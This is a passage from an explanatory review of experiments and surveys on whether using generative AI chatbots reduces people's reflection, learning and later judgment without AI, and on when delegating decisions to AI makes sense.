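The time limit made little difference to how often people followed the AI's wrong answers (74.6% without it and 72.3% with it). But with the limit, fewer of those who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. Some of the others may have run out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

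### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

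| Questions answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The table makes this result less encouraging. Pay and feedback helped people think better with or without AI, but there is no sign that they reduced the damage from wrong chatbot answers. Those answers lowered the paid group's accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the unpaid group, though the difference may be due to chance. People who can solve a puzzle alone have more to lose and less to gain from asking the chatbot. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the chatbot raised the unpaid group's accuracy from 42.4% to 49.6%, while the paid group did about as well with it as without it.

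Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. Other researchers have varied them separately.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation with an AI assistant. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant and could change their answers. In the first experiment, which had 123 students, the assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. People who saw the correct answers learned to tell reliable assistants from unreliable ones. Across the experiments, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded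 people 48% of the time and the right one 38%, so they evidently couldn't tell which kind they had from five minutes of discussion.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the financial incentives. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, with 314 participants, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%.

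In a later experiment, some participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI slightly less (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4), and their accuracy with AI available rose from 10% to 17%. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the stakes before every question, people declined to answer 8%, compared with 41% for those who faced the same stakes without AI.

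So money alone makes people somewhat more careful, and feedback lets them find out whether they need to be. Feedback is harder to arrange at work. The grants officer can check within a minute whether a budget includes staff pay, but she will probably never learn whether a clinic she refused would have succeeded.

### What can an AI that fails half the time show?

Real chatbots get far fewer than half of these puzzles wrong. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces results from a 2023 study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, who wrote 150 new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People got 38% right and ChatGPT-4 got 96%. Someone who had used such a chatbot before had good reason to expect it to be right about the bat-and-ball puzzle. Nave accepts this point, saying in the interview with The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes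 sense to surrender to it".

The first experiment even suggests how reliable an AI has to be before people do better with it than without it. If it is right with probability q, and people use it in the same way whatever q is, their expected accuracy in per cent is

31.5 + 39.5q

When q is above about 0.36, this exceeds the 45.8% that people scored without AI. An AI that was right 96% of the time would raise their score to about 69%. If the goal is to minimise effort and errors together, most of these participants were right to ask the chatbot, even though it sometimes misled them.

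The same calculation for the paid group gives a break-even point of about 0.53. An AI has to be better to help people who think more carefully on their own.

The planted errors are a good test of whether people check the AI's answers, because checking these answers takes only a few seconds. They can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, where its errors may be less frequent but harder to check.

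It is also unclear whether people would catch more errors or fewer if errors were rarer. Participants with feedback saw the chatbot fail about half the time they relied on it, which gave them strong reason to become suspicious. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI advice at first and did so less only when they saw evidence that it was inaccurate. Someone whose chatbot is right 96% of the time will rarely see such evidence. The 42% rejection rate in the paid group may therefore be higher than we should expect with a good AI, for the same reason that Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when their AI was better.

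Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design avoids this difficulty because the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so relying on it cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had to judge the tool by what they knew, and nobody had told them that it was bad at these questions. The experiments used a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. The stronger models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A participant who was used to a stronger model might reasonably have expected a right answer.

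The rise in confidence is harder to justify. When no money was at stake, people's average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when they could consult the AI, while their accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. A careful person might well have used the AI's answer about the colour of a uniform as her best guess, but she would have had little reason to be so sure of it.

### Asking first or thinking first

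In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a task closer to the decisions of a grants officer or a judge than puzzles with one right answer are. Their 393 participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and released the company from future liability. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

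Roughly half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. Within each group, people were randomly assigned access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot had all seven documents. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy.

| Access to AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
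|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When AI access helped most depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001 for the interaction). With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it at the end. They also scored higher than people with no AI, but that difference was not significant.

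With 30 minutes, people who began alone instead had the higher average essay scores. None of the score differences between these four groups was significant, so the paper's abstract goes too far, as far as the essays are concerned, in saying that access from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time.

The clearest result is that more time mostly helped people who began by working alone. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without AI scored 3.0 points higher, and people with late access scored 3.9 points higher. The difference was only 1.2 points, though still significant, for people with AI throughout, and 0.7 points for those with early access.

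The records of what people did suggest why. With more time, people who started without AI made about two more arguments that hadn't appeared in any chatbot response they received, while this number hardly changed for people who had AI from the start. Those who had AI from the start rarely copied its text, and when they had 30 minutes, they most often described using it to verify or clarify something. Zhi and colleagues think the chatbot's first answers may still have anchored them by influencing which documents and ideas they pursued.

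Among people with 30 minutes, those with AI throughout could summarise fewer of the documents afterwards than those without AI (2.0 against 3.0 out of seven) and correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer sources (34% against 44%). Both differences were significant. Those with early access also remembered less than those without AI, but that difference fell just short of significance.

Working without any AI also had a drawback. Among people given 30 minutes, those who never had AI wrote significantly more one-sided essays than those who got it at the end, although the two groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people with late access at first gave only reasons to reject the offer, then added about two reasons each in favour after using the chatbot. One of them had asked it for pros and cons "to strengthen my argument", so it's hard to tell whether these people reconsidered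 their decision or only made their essays look more balanced.

The scoring can't settle that question either, because an argument earned a point whether the participant thought of it or took it from the chatbot. Part of the benefit of using AI early under time pressure may therefore be the chatbot's own reasoning. The score also doesn't measure whether the decision was wise. For someone with ten minutes and seven documents, the results still give a fair reason to ask the chatbot first. With half an hour, it seems better to read and form a view before asking, and some designers have built tools that make people do so.

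### What people report about their own work

Experiments like these last an hour at most. To study ordinary work, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three occasions when they had used it and said whether they had thought critically. They said they had in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

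People reported less critical thinking on tasks where they were more confident in the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). For example, a 60% chance of reporting it would fall to about 43% with one more point of confidence. People reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task, and also when they were more confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. General trust in AI made no detectable difference after accounting for these judgments about the task.

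Most people also said that thinking took less effort with AI. They reported less effort in 79% of examples for understanding and organising ideas, but in only 55% for evaluating them. Lee and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people using AI put less effort into gathering information and solving problems themselves, and more into verifying information and fitting the AI's answers to their needs. One nurse, for instance, had ChatGPT write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and then checked it against her hospital's guidelines.

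Checking of this kind takes thought, but it is only part of making a deliberate decision. When people explained how they had thought critically, 125 of the 319 mentioned testing the output against objective criteria and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. Only six mentioned working out their goal before they turned to the AI. People may do this without thinking to report it, so the low number is weak evidence that they skip this step. It is consistent with the case of the grants officer, who checked a scoring sheet but never asked what the fund was for.

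Those who didn't think critically often had sensible reasons. Fifty-five people said their task was too trivial to need it, as when summarising the minutes of a meeting, and 44 said they lacked time. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk dismissal, and wrote that this didn't leave "much room to ponder over the result". In that case the quota may discourage reflection more than the AI does.

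For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in spring 2025. They asked how the students used AI in their courses and how they usually studied, rather than about particular tasks. Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand why things work. A difference of one standard deviation in AI use went with a difference of 0.66 standard deviations in reflection, 0.41 in critical thinking and 0.21 in the need to understand. The pattern was much the same for students with more and less experience of AI.

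### Why the surveys can't settle what causes what

AI use might make students less reflective. But students who don't much like reflecting might also use AI more, and a heavy workload could lead students to reflect less and use AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues say they report associations, not causes, although their paper often describes AI use as affecting students' habits.

There is some evidence that less reflective people choose AI more. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave found that people who opened the chatbot at least twice scored lower on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, than people who opened it once or never (3.36 against 3.57). A few minutes with a chatbot are unlikely to have changed such a stable trait, so most of this difference probably existed beforehand. The difference is small, though, and doesn't rule out that using AI also makes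 people less reflective.

The workers' survey has a similar problem. An easy task gives people good reason to trust the AI and little reason to think hard, so trust and less thinking would occur together even if trust had no effect on thinking. All 936 examples involved AI, so people could compare the effort with that of working without AI only from memory or imagination. Lee and colleagues note that "less effort" might mean people do the same thinking with more support, leave some of it to the AI, or think less overall. People may also be describing how easy the whole task felt rather than how much they thought about it.

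People don't necessarily notice how well they are thinking. When Zhi and colleagues asked participants to rate their own critical thinking after the essay task, the ratings hardly differed between those with and without AI, even where their memory of the documents did. If people can't detect a change an hour after it happens, a survey about their habits over a whole term may miss it, or measure their opinion of AI instead. In the student survey, answers about trust in AI were closely related to answers about reflection, scoring 0.84 on an index where 0.90 was the limit for treating the two as separate. The two sets of questions may therefore partly measure one general attitude.

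Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be caught in a cycle in which using AI weakens their habits of thinking, and weaker habits lead them to use more AI. This is possible, and it would explain why there is evidence for both effects. But they questioned each student only once, so they could not observe a cycle developing over time.

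## Does using AI weaken judgment once the AI is gone?

Someone who copies a chatbot's answer to one puzzle may still be able to solve the next one alone. Most of the experiments so far measured how people worked while AI was available, so they provide evidence about the reflection claim. Testing the judgment claim, that people judge less well without AI after working with it, requires studies that test people after the AI is taken away.

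To find out whether using AI weakens people's judgment once it is gone, researchers have to randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Ideally they would repeat the test weeks or months later, since people may do badly just after losing a tool for temporary reasons, such as annoyance.

Even then, a low score can have several causes. Suppose the grants officer has used her assistant for a year and the system goes down. She may have become worse at reading budgets. A new colleague who has always had the assistant may never have learned to read them. Or both may be able to read a budget but give up quickly because they are used to getting an answer in seconds. An employer would need to respond differently in each case, and most studies can't fully separate these causes.

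### Fractions without the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone.

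People could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on how many they got right, and the instructions said there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admission test. People could use GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three without it.

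| Final questions, without AI | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

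The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this filter by copying its answers. The filter and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 controls (26%) but only six of the 191 people with AI (3%). If the AI group had the same share of weak participants as the controls, about 44 of them stayed in. In the extreme case where those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, the same as the controls.

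Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. They gave everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and dropped only people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed similar shares of both groups (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). They also gave the controls a sidebar of already-seen solutions and removed it at the same time as the chatbot. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but persisted (p = 0.019).

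The reading experiment also filtered people by a question they answered before they had AI, and its gap was 13 points. There were only 168 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

In all three experiments, the difference in skipping is about half the difference in solving. If the AI users would have solved the extra problems they skipped, skipping explains about half of their lower scores. The rest is unlikely to be a loss of ability, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The AI users may have tried less hard on the problems they attempted. The controls had also just practised on 11 or 12 problems by themselves, and people get better at fractions with practice.

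### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. Chat records broadly supported those who said they hadn't used it.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% |
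| Not available (controls) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the table, people who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than people who never had one, though both groups worked without help. Ignoring the chatbot could not have improved their fractions, so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less keen. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems are a crude measure of skill or motivation.

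Random assignment allows a rough check of whether getting answers does the damage. If the chatbot harmed only the 61% of the AI group who asked for answers, the whole group's 6-point gap implies that they lost about 10 points (6 ÷ 0.61). They were 12 points behind the controls, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to. People who never struggle with a problem may also not learn that they can solve it. The experiments tested neither explanation. Another possibility is that participants, who were paid a fixed fee, saw little point in doing work that a tool had been doing for them a minute earlier, whereas a doctor or a judge has stronger reasons to keep going.

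The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether months of use would strengthen it.

### Learning something new with AI

Many people use AI for work they haven't yet learned to do, and the main risk for them is that they never learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

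The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives 17%. The group didn't finish significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes working with the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and learned to find them by having to fix them.

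Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Twelve people had AI write or repair their code, and the average scores for their three patterns ranged from 24% to 39%. Another 12 asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and the averages for their three patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. The two people who averaged 86% had AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked. These groups are too small to establish much, and people had again chosen their own approach.

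In early versions of Shen and Tamkin's study, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers moved to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check. Liu and colleagues, who also recruited online, asked people not to use other AI. If some people secretly did, the differences between groups in that study could look larger or smaller than they really were, depending on which group did it more.

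*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which researchers assigned nearly a thousand school pupils to practise mathematics with a plain chatbot, a tutoring version with safeguards for learning, or no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. Compared with pupils who had no AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the plain version and 127% higher with the tutoring version. When the AI was taken away, pupils who had used the plain version got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss, but its gains in practice did not carry over to work without AI.

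This is better evidence that the kind of help matters than the usage patterns are, because the pupils did not choose their version. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT-4 also made mistakes, which pupils copied without understanding the material. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but pupils could copy its correct answers just as easily.

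### When students learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In this trial, 211 students at Middlebury College had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students took a test without AI immediately afterward, and 204 returned about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

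Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the controls, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead (p = 0.027). Their second essays were clearer and more relevant to the question, but the improvement in overall quality was not significant.

They had also cheated more often on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the gain.

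Most of these students used ChatGPT as a tutor: according to the chat records, 57% of those allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts, while 31% asked it to draft text. On average, AI access led students to spend less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Students who mostly had the AI do the work produced much better essays while they had access to it, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who worked with the AI on their own ideas and questions seemed to keep more of their gains, though this comparison is imprecise and these students, too, had chosen their approach.

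The time limit may have helped. Students with and without AI spent about the same time learning, because they had little else to do in the laboratory. At home, a student might use AI to finish early and then stop studying. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

They also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, in which AI improved learning by a modest 0.18 standard deviations on average. Many of the AI systems in these experiments were designed to teach, and the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner.

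Few experiments retest people later, and the results conflict. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments in which people who had used AI did better when tested later, after 24 hours in one and a week in the other. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates did worse after AI-assisted coursework, and the deficit lasted. So far, the follow-ups don't support the claim that AI use generally leaves people less able, but they give some reason to worry about people who have AI do the work they are supposed to be learning to do.

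### Lawyers, programmers and doctors

Studies of professionals over months or years come closer to the grants officer's situation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group.

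Junior lawyers who had used AI performed about as well as the controls on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the tasks that others would have learned from. An average can hide this kind of harm, which matters to an employer who needs every junior lawyer to become competent.

According to Yao, call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during AI outages than they had before they got it. They had more experience by then, so the AI may not be why they were faster, but the outages didn't reveal a loss of skill.

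Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she inferred it from how people practised. Someone who has AI write the code will probably solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts on the others, and make fewer quick corrections.

Among most users, those who showed more of this pattern after ChatGPT's release improved less in the site's contests. Users one standard deviation higher on the pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant association among users who had reached the finals of two international competitions that prohibit AI.

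Within one of these competitions, the association was reversed. Among finalists who had taken up competitive programming since AI coding tools arrived, those who shifted more towards the pattern were on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that some people replace practice with AI while others use AI to practise better, and qualifying rounds without AI filter out the first group.

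This explanation fits the results, but the data can't prove it. Programmers who are simply getting better will also solve more problems on the first attempt, and Yao tests this alternative but can't completely rule it out. The website's contests were unsupervised, so some people's ratings may reflect help from AI. A shortfall of 6% over about three years is slower progress rather than a collapse in skill, and Yao uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form.

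The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from colonoscopy and does not involve generative AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors whose hospitals had introduced an AI system that helps detect polyps. In examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterward, according to Yao. The "about 6%" in the *International AI Safety Report* apparently refers to this difference in percentage points, which is a relative fall of about 21%.

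If AI caused a fall of that size, it matters a great deal to patients. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI may also have changed. Even if the doctors did get worse, they may have become less vigilant because they were used to the system pointing things out, and they might recover quickly without it.

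### The brain-recording study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study from MIT, received far more public attention than any of these trials. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. People using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. In a final session, some of them wrote without ChatGPT, and their connectivity was still weaker than that of people who had written unaided all along. Kosmyna and colleagues call this an accumulating "cognitive debt".

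Only 18 people took part in that final session, some giving up ChatGPT and others trying it for the first time. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. The people giving up ChatGPT were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had practised this in three earlier sessions. Practice alone could therefore explain a difference between the groups, even if ChatGPT did no harm.

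Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* compares the study's design to Shen and Tamkin's and questions whether such papers prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers assume. Brain recordings are also weak evidence about judgment. Lower connectivity might mean that someone is thinking less or that she finds the task easier, and neither shows whether she would make a worse decision.

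### Can fractions tell us about judgment?

Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments solved fraction problems, which have right answers, and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake. When the grants officer decides what her fund is for, nobody can give her the solution. She could become slower at arithmetic and still be excellent at making that decision.

Other tasks are somewhat closer to her work. Reading comprehension is part of judging any application. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions to cover the skills people need to supervise AI-written code, including finding errors and understanding why a design is suitable. Someone who can't do these things can't sensibly approve the code. Spotting a polyp depends mostly on trained attention, as does spotting a missing cost in a budget.

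People use these skills to judge, but they can have all of them and still judge badly. A programmer can understand every line of a program and fail to ask whether the company should build it. None of the experiments measured whether people had become worse at choosing criteria, noticing an option nobody had listed, or deciding how much a risk matters.

One reason the results might still carry over is that deliberation takes persistence, as when the officer reread 11 applications after dropping "track record". If AI makes people give up sooner on fraction problems, it may also make them give up sooner on that kind of rereading. But Liu and colleagues measured persistence as brief, unpaid extra effort within the same task, and they warn against applying the finding to all tasks.

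The second is that people may learn judgment by doing the routine work. A junior officer who has read hundreds of budgets can probably sense which projects are likely to fail. If an assistant reads the budgets, she may never develop that sense, even if her job description only requires her to make the final choice. Experienced officers would be less affected, at least at first, because they have already developed it. The results for senior and junior patent lawyers are consistent with this explanation, though one experiment is weak evidence for it.

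Judgment could also improve. An officer who doesn't have to add up budgets has more time to visit clinics and talk to applicants. If she uses the time that way, she may learn more about what makes a project succeed than she would have from the arithmetic. The Middlebury students made a similar exchange when they wrote less and read more.

### A theory of managers' judgment

Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues address this broader kind of judgment in a model published online by the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026. They ask what generative AI does to managers' *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, explains it as the ability to make moral decisions that fit the circumstances, which includes knowing what deserves attention and applying lessons from experience.

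The model has two paths. On the first, a manager under time pressure asks AI how to handle a problem, such as a dispute with a supplier, and moves on. She saves time, but she doesn't talk to the supplier, ask colleagues who see the matter differently, or find out why the proposed solution seems sensible. If she does this repeatedly, she gets less of the experience that builds judgment. Lindebaum and colleagues call the result "epistemic de-skilling".

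On the second path, the manager knows she will have to explain and defend her decision. She uses AI to challenge her assumptions and explore alternatives, and when it can't properly explain its answer, she has to work out the reasons herself. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* calls this "epistemic up-skilling" and says it takes persistent effort.

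As Nordqvist points out, this theory still needs testing. Lindebaum and colleagues did not measure any managers' judgment before or after they used AI. The trials make the first path plausible, since people who had AI do the work generally did worst without it. In Zhi and colleagues' council experiment, starting with AI seemed to help most under a tight deadline. If the theory is right, this help comes with a trade-off, because managers learn least from their decisions under those same deadlines.

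The second path depends on managers finding the gaps in an AI's explanation. This may be harder than the theory assumes, because current systems can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. Most of the specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment justified their choices by repeating the AI agent's arguments. A manager who has to defend her decision to a board could do the same, and the board might be satisfied. Accountability would probably help more if the people reviewing the decision knew the case well enough to ask questions the AI had not answered.

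### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave professional decision-makers an AI system for months, then took it away and measured how well they decided what to value or approve. The patent lawyers' trial comes closest, but it tested legal drafting. The colonoscopy study followed professionals at work, but it tested detection and had no random assignment. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned students and followed up with them, but the students had used AI for at most 35 minutes in the experiment.

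A large foundation could run the missing experiment by giving a random half of its grants officers an AI assistant for six months, then switching it off and asking all the officers to assess the same 20 new applications. They would have to say what the fund is for, choose their own criteria and explain their decisions.

Researchers would have no official ranking to mark the officers against, but they could still plant problems with clear answers. One budget might leave out staff pay, and an obvious criterion might exclude every new group. Researchers could count how many officers notice these problems, how many suggest something other than approving or rejecting an application as it stands, and how many refuse one applicant for a reason that applies equally to another they funded. They could also record how long officers keep working before they settle on a ranking.

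If the officers who had used the assistant did worse, the foundation should keep it turned off and repeat the test with new applications a month later. Officers who were just out of practice should have caught up by then.

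## When is it reasonable to hand a decision to AI, and can people tell?

A grants officer who has become worse at reading budgets can still run a good fund if she knows this and leaves them to an AI assistant. Even an officer who reads budgets well may have better uses for her time. AI is more accurate than people at many tasks. Shaw and Nave, who coined the term "cognitive surrender", accept that it is not inherently irrational.

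So someone who delegates a lot may still be able to choose what to delegate. The test is whether she hands over the right decisions.

### How much choosing well is worth

Suppose the officer gets equal numbers of easy and hard cases, and judges 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. The assistant judges 80% of each kind correctly.

| What she hands over | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Overall |
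|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Only the hard cases | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Only the easy cases | 80% | 50% | 65% |

In the last row, AI handles the easy cases and a person handles the hard ones. This is worse here than using no AI, even though many people would find the arrangement natural, because the assistant is less accurate than she is on the easy cases and gives her no help with the hard ones.

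In practice she will sort some cases correctly and others not. If she recognises a case as easy or hard with probability r, and hands over the ones she thinks are hard, her overall accuracy in per cent is

65 + 20r

If she sorts the cases at random, r is 0.5 and she gets 75% right, which is less than she would get by handing everything to the AI. Choosing case by case is better only if she judges her own limits well enough to sort more than three-quarters of the cases correctly.

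The better the AI, the harder it is to gain by choosing which cases to hand over. If the AI were right on 70% of both easy and hard cases, sorting them slightly better than chance would be enough to beat handing over everything. If it were right on 90%, even perfect sorting would not do better than handing over everything. These examples assume the AI is equally good at easy and hard cases, but real systems sometimes fail at things people find easy.

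### What accuracy leaves out

The officer stays responsible for a decision she delegates to an AI assistant, because the assistant can't be fired for a bad refusal and somebody has to answer for it. She can still delegate, since people also answer for the accountants and panels they pick. But she needs some reason to believe that the assistant suits the kind of case she gives it, and some way to find out if it doesn't. Her responsibility is a stronger reason for these checks than for making the decision herself. If she is less accurate than the assistant and overrules it to show that she is in charge, the clinics get worse decisions.

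The 80% in the example also only makes sense if there is a right answer. When the officer decides whether to favour the neediest projects or the most workable ones, an AI could at most predict what she would conclude. Even that may be impossible beforehand, because people partly find out what they value by working through cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also treats values as something each person has to discover, and describes an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's as a risk, even a well-intentioned one.

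One objection is that people have always taken values from parents, teachers and friends. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not harmful in itself, but say it becomes harmful when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of the facts, or with judgments or actions that don't fit her own values. Even in a decision about values, the officer can delegate a good deal of the work, such as estimating what each option would cost and whom it would reach.

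A delegation that makes sense for each person can also make a group less accurate. Suppose five reviewers each judge a case correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

If all five reviewers on the panel copy a model that is right 90% of the time, the panel is also right 90% of the time. Copying the model makes each reviewer more accurate but the panel less accurate. The reviewers also never disagree, so nothing prompts them to look at a case again. All five will reject a clinic that the model underrates, and so will any other foundation that uses the same model.

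Real reviewers aren't fully independent either, because they read the same files and often have similar training. If the files mislead everybody in one case out of ten, and each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right only about 89% of the time, slightly worse than copying the model. The case for separate human judgment therefore depends on how much people's mistakes differ from one another's and from the AI's.

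People and AI models may not be very different. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that both often rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that whether a person and a model do better together than either alone depends heavily on how much their errors overlap. On a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions for this by default, and prompting them to err differently from people had little effect.

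### Are people and AI better together?

The officer could look at the assistant's answer in each case and then decide, rather than handing over whole cases. This sounds safer, and hundreds of experiments have tested similar arrangements.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few of the AI systems were generative, so the results mostly describe earlier kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Both papers report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

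| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
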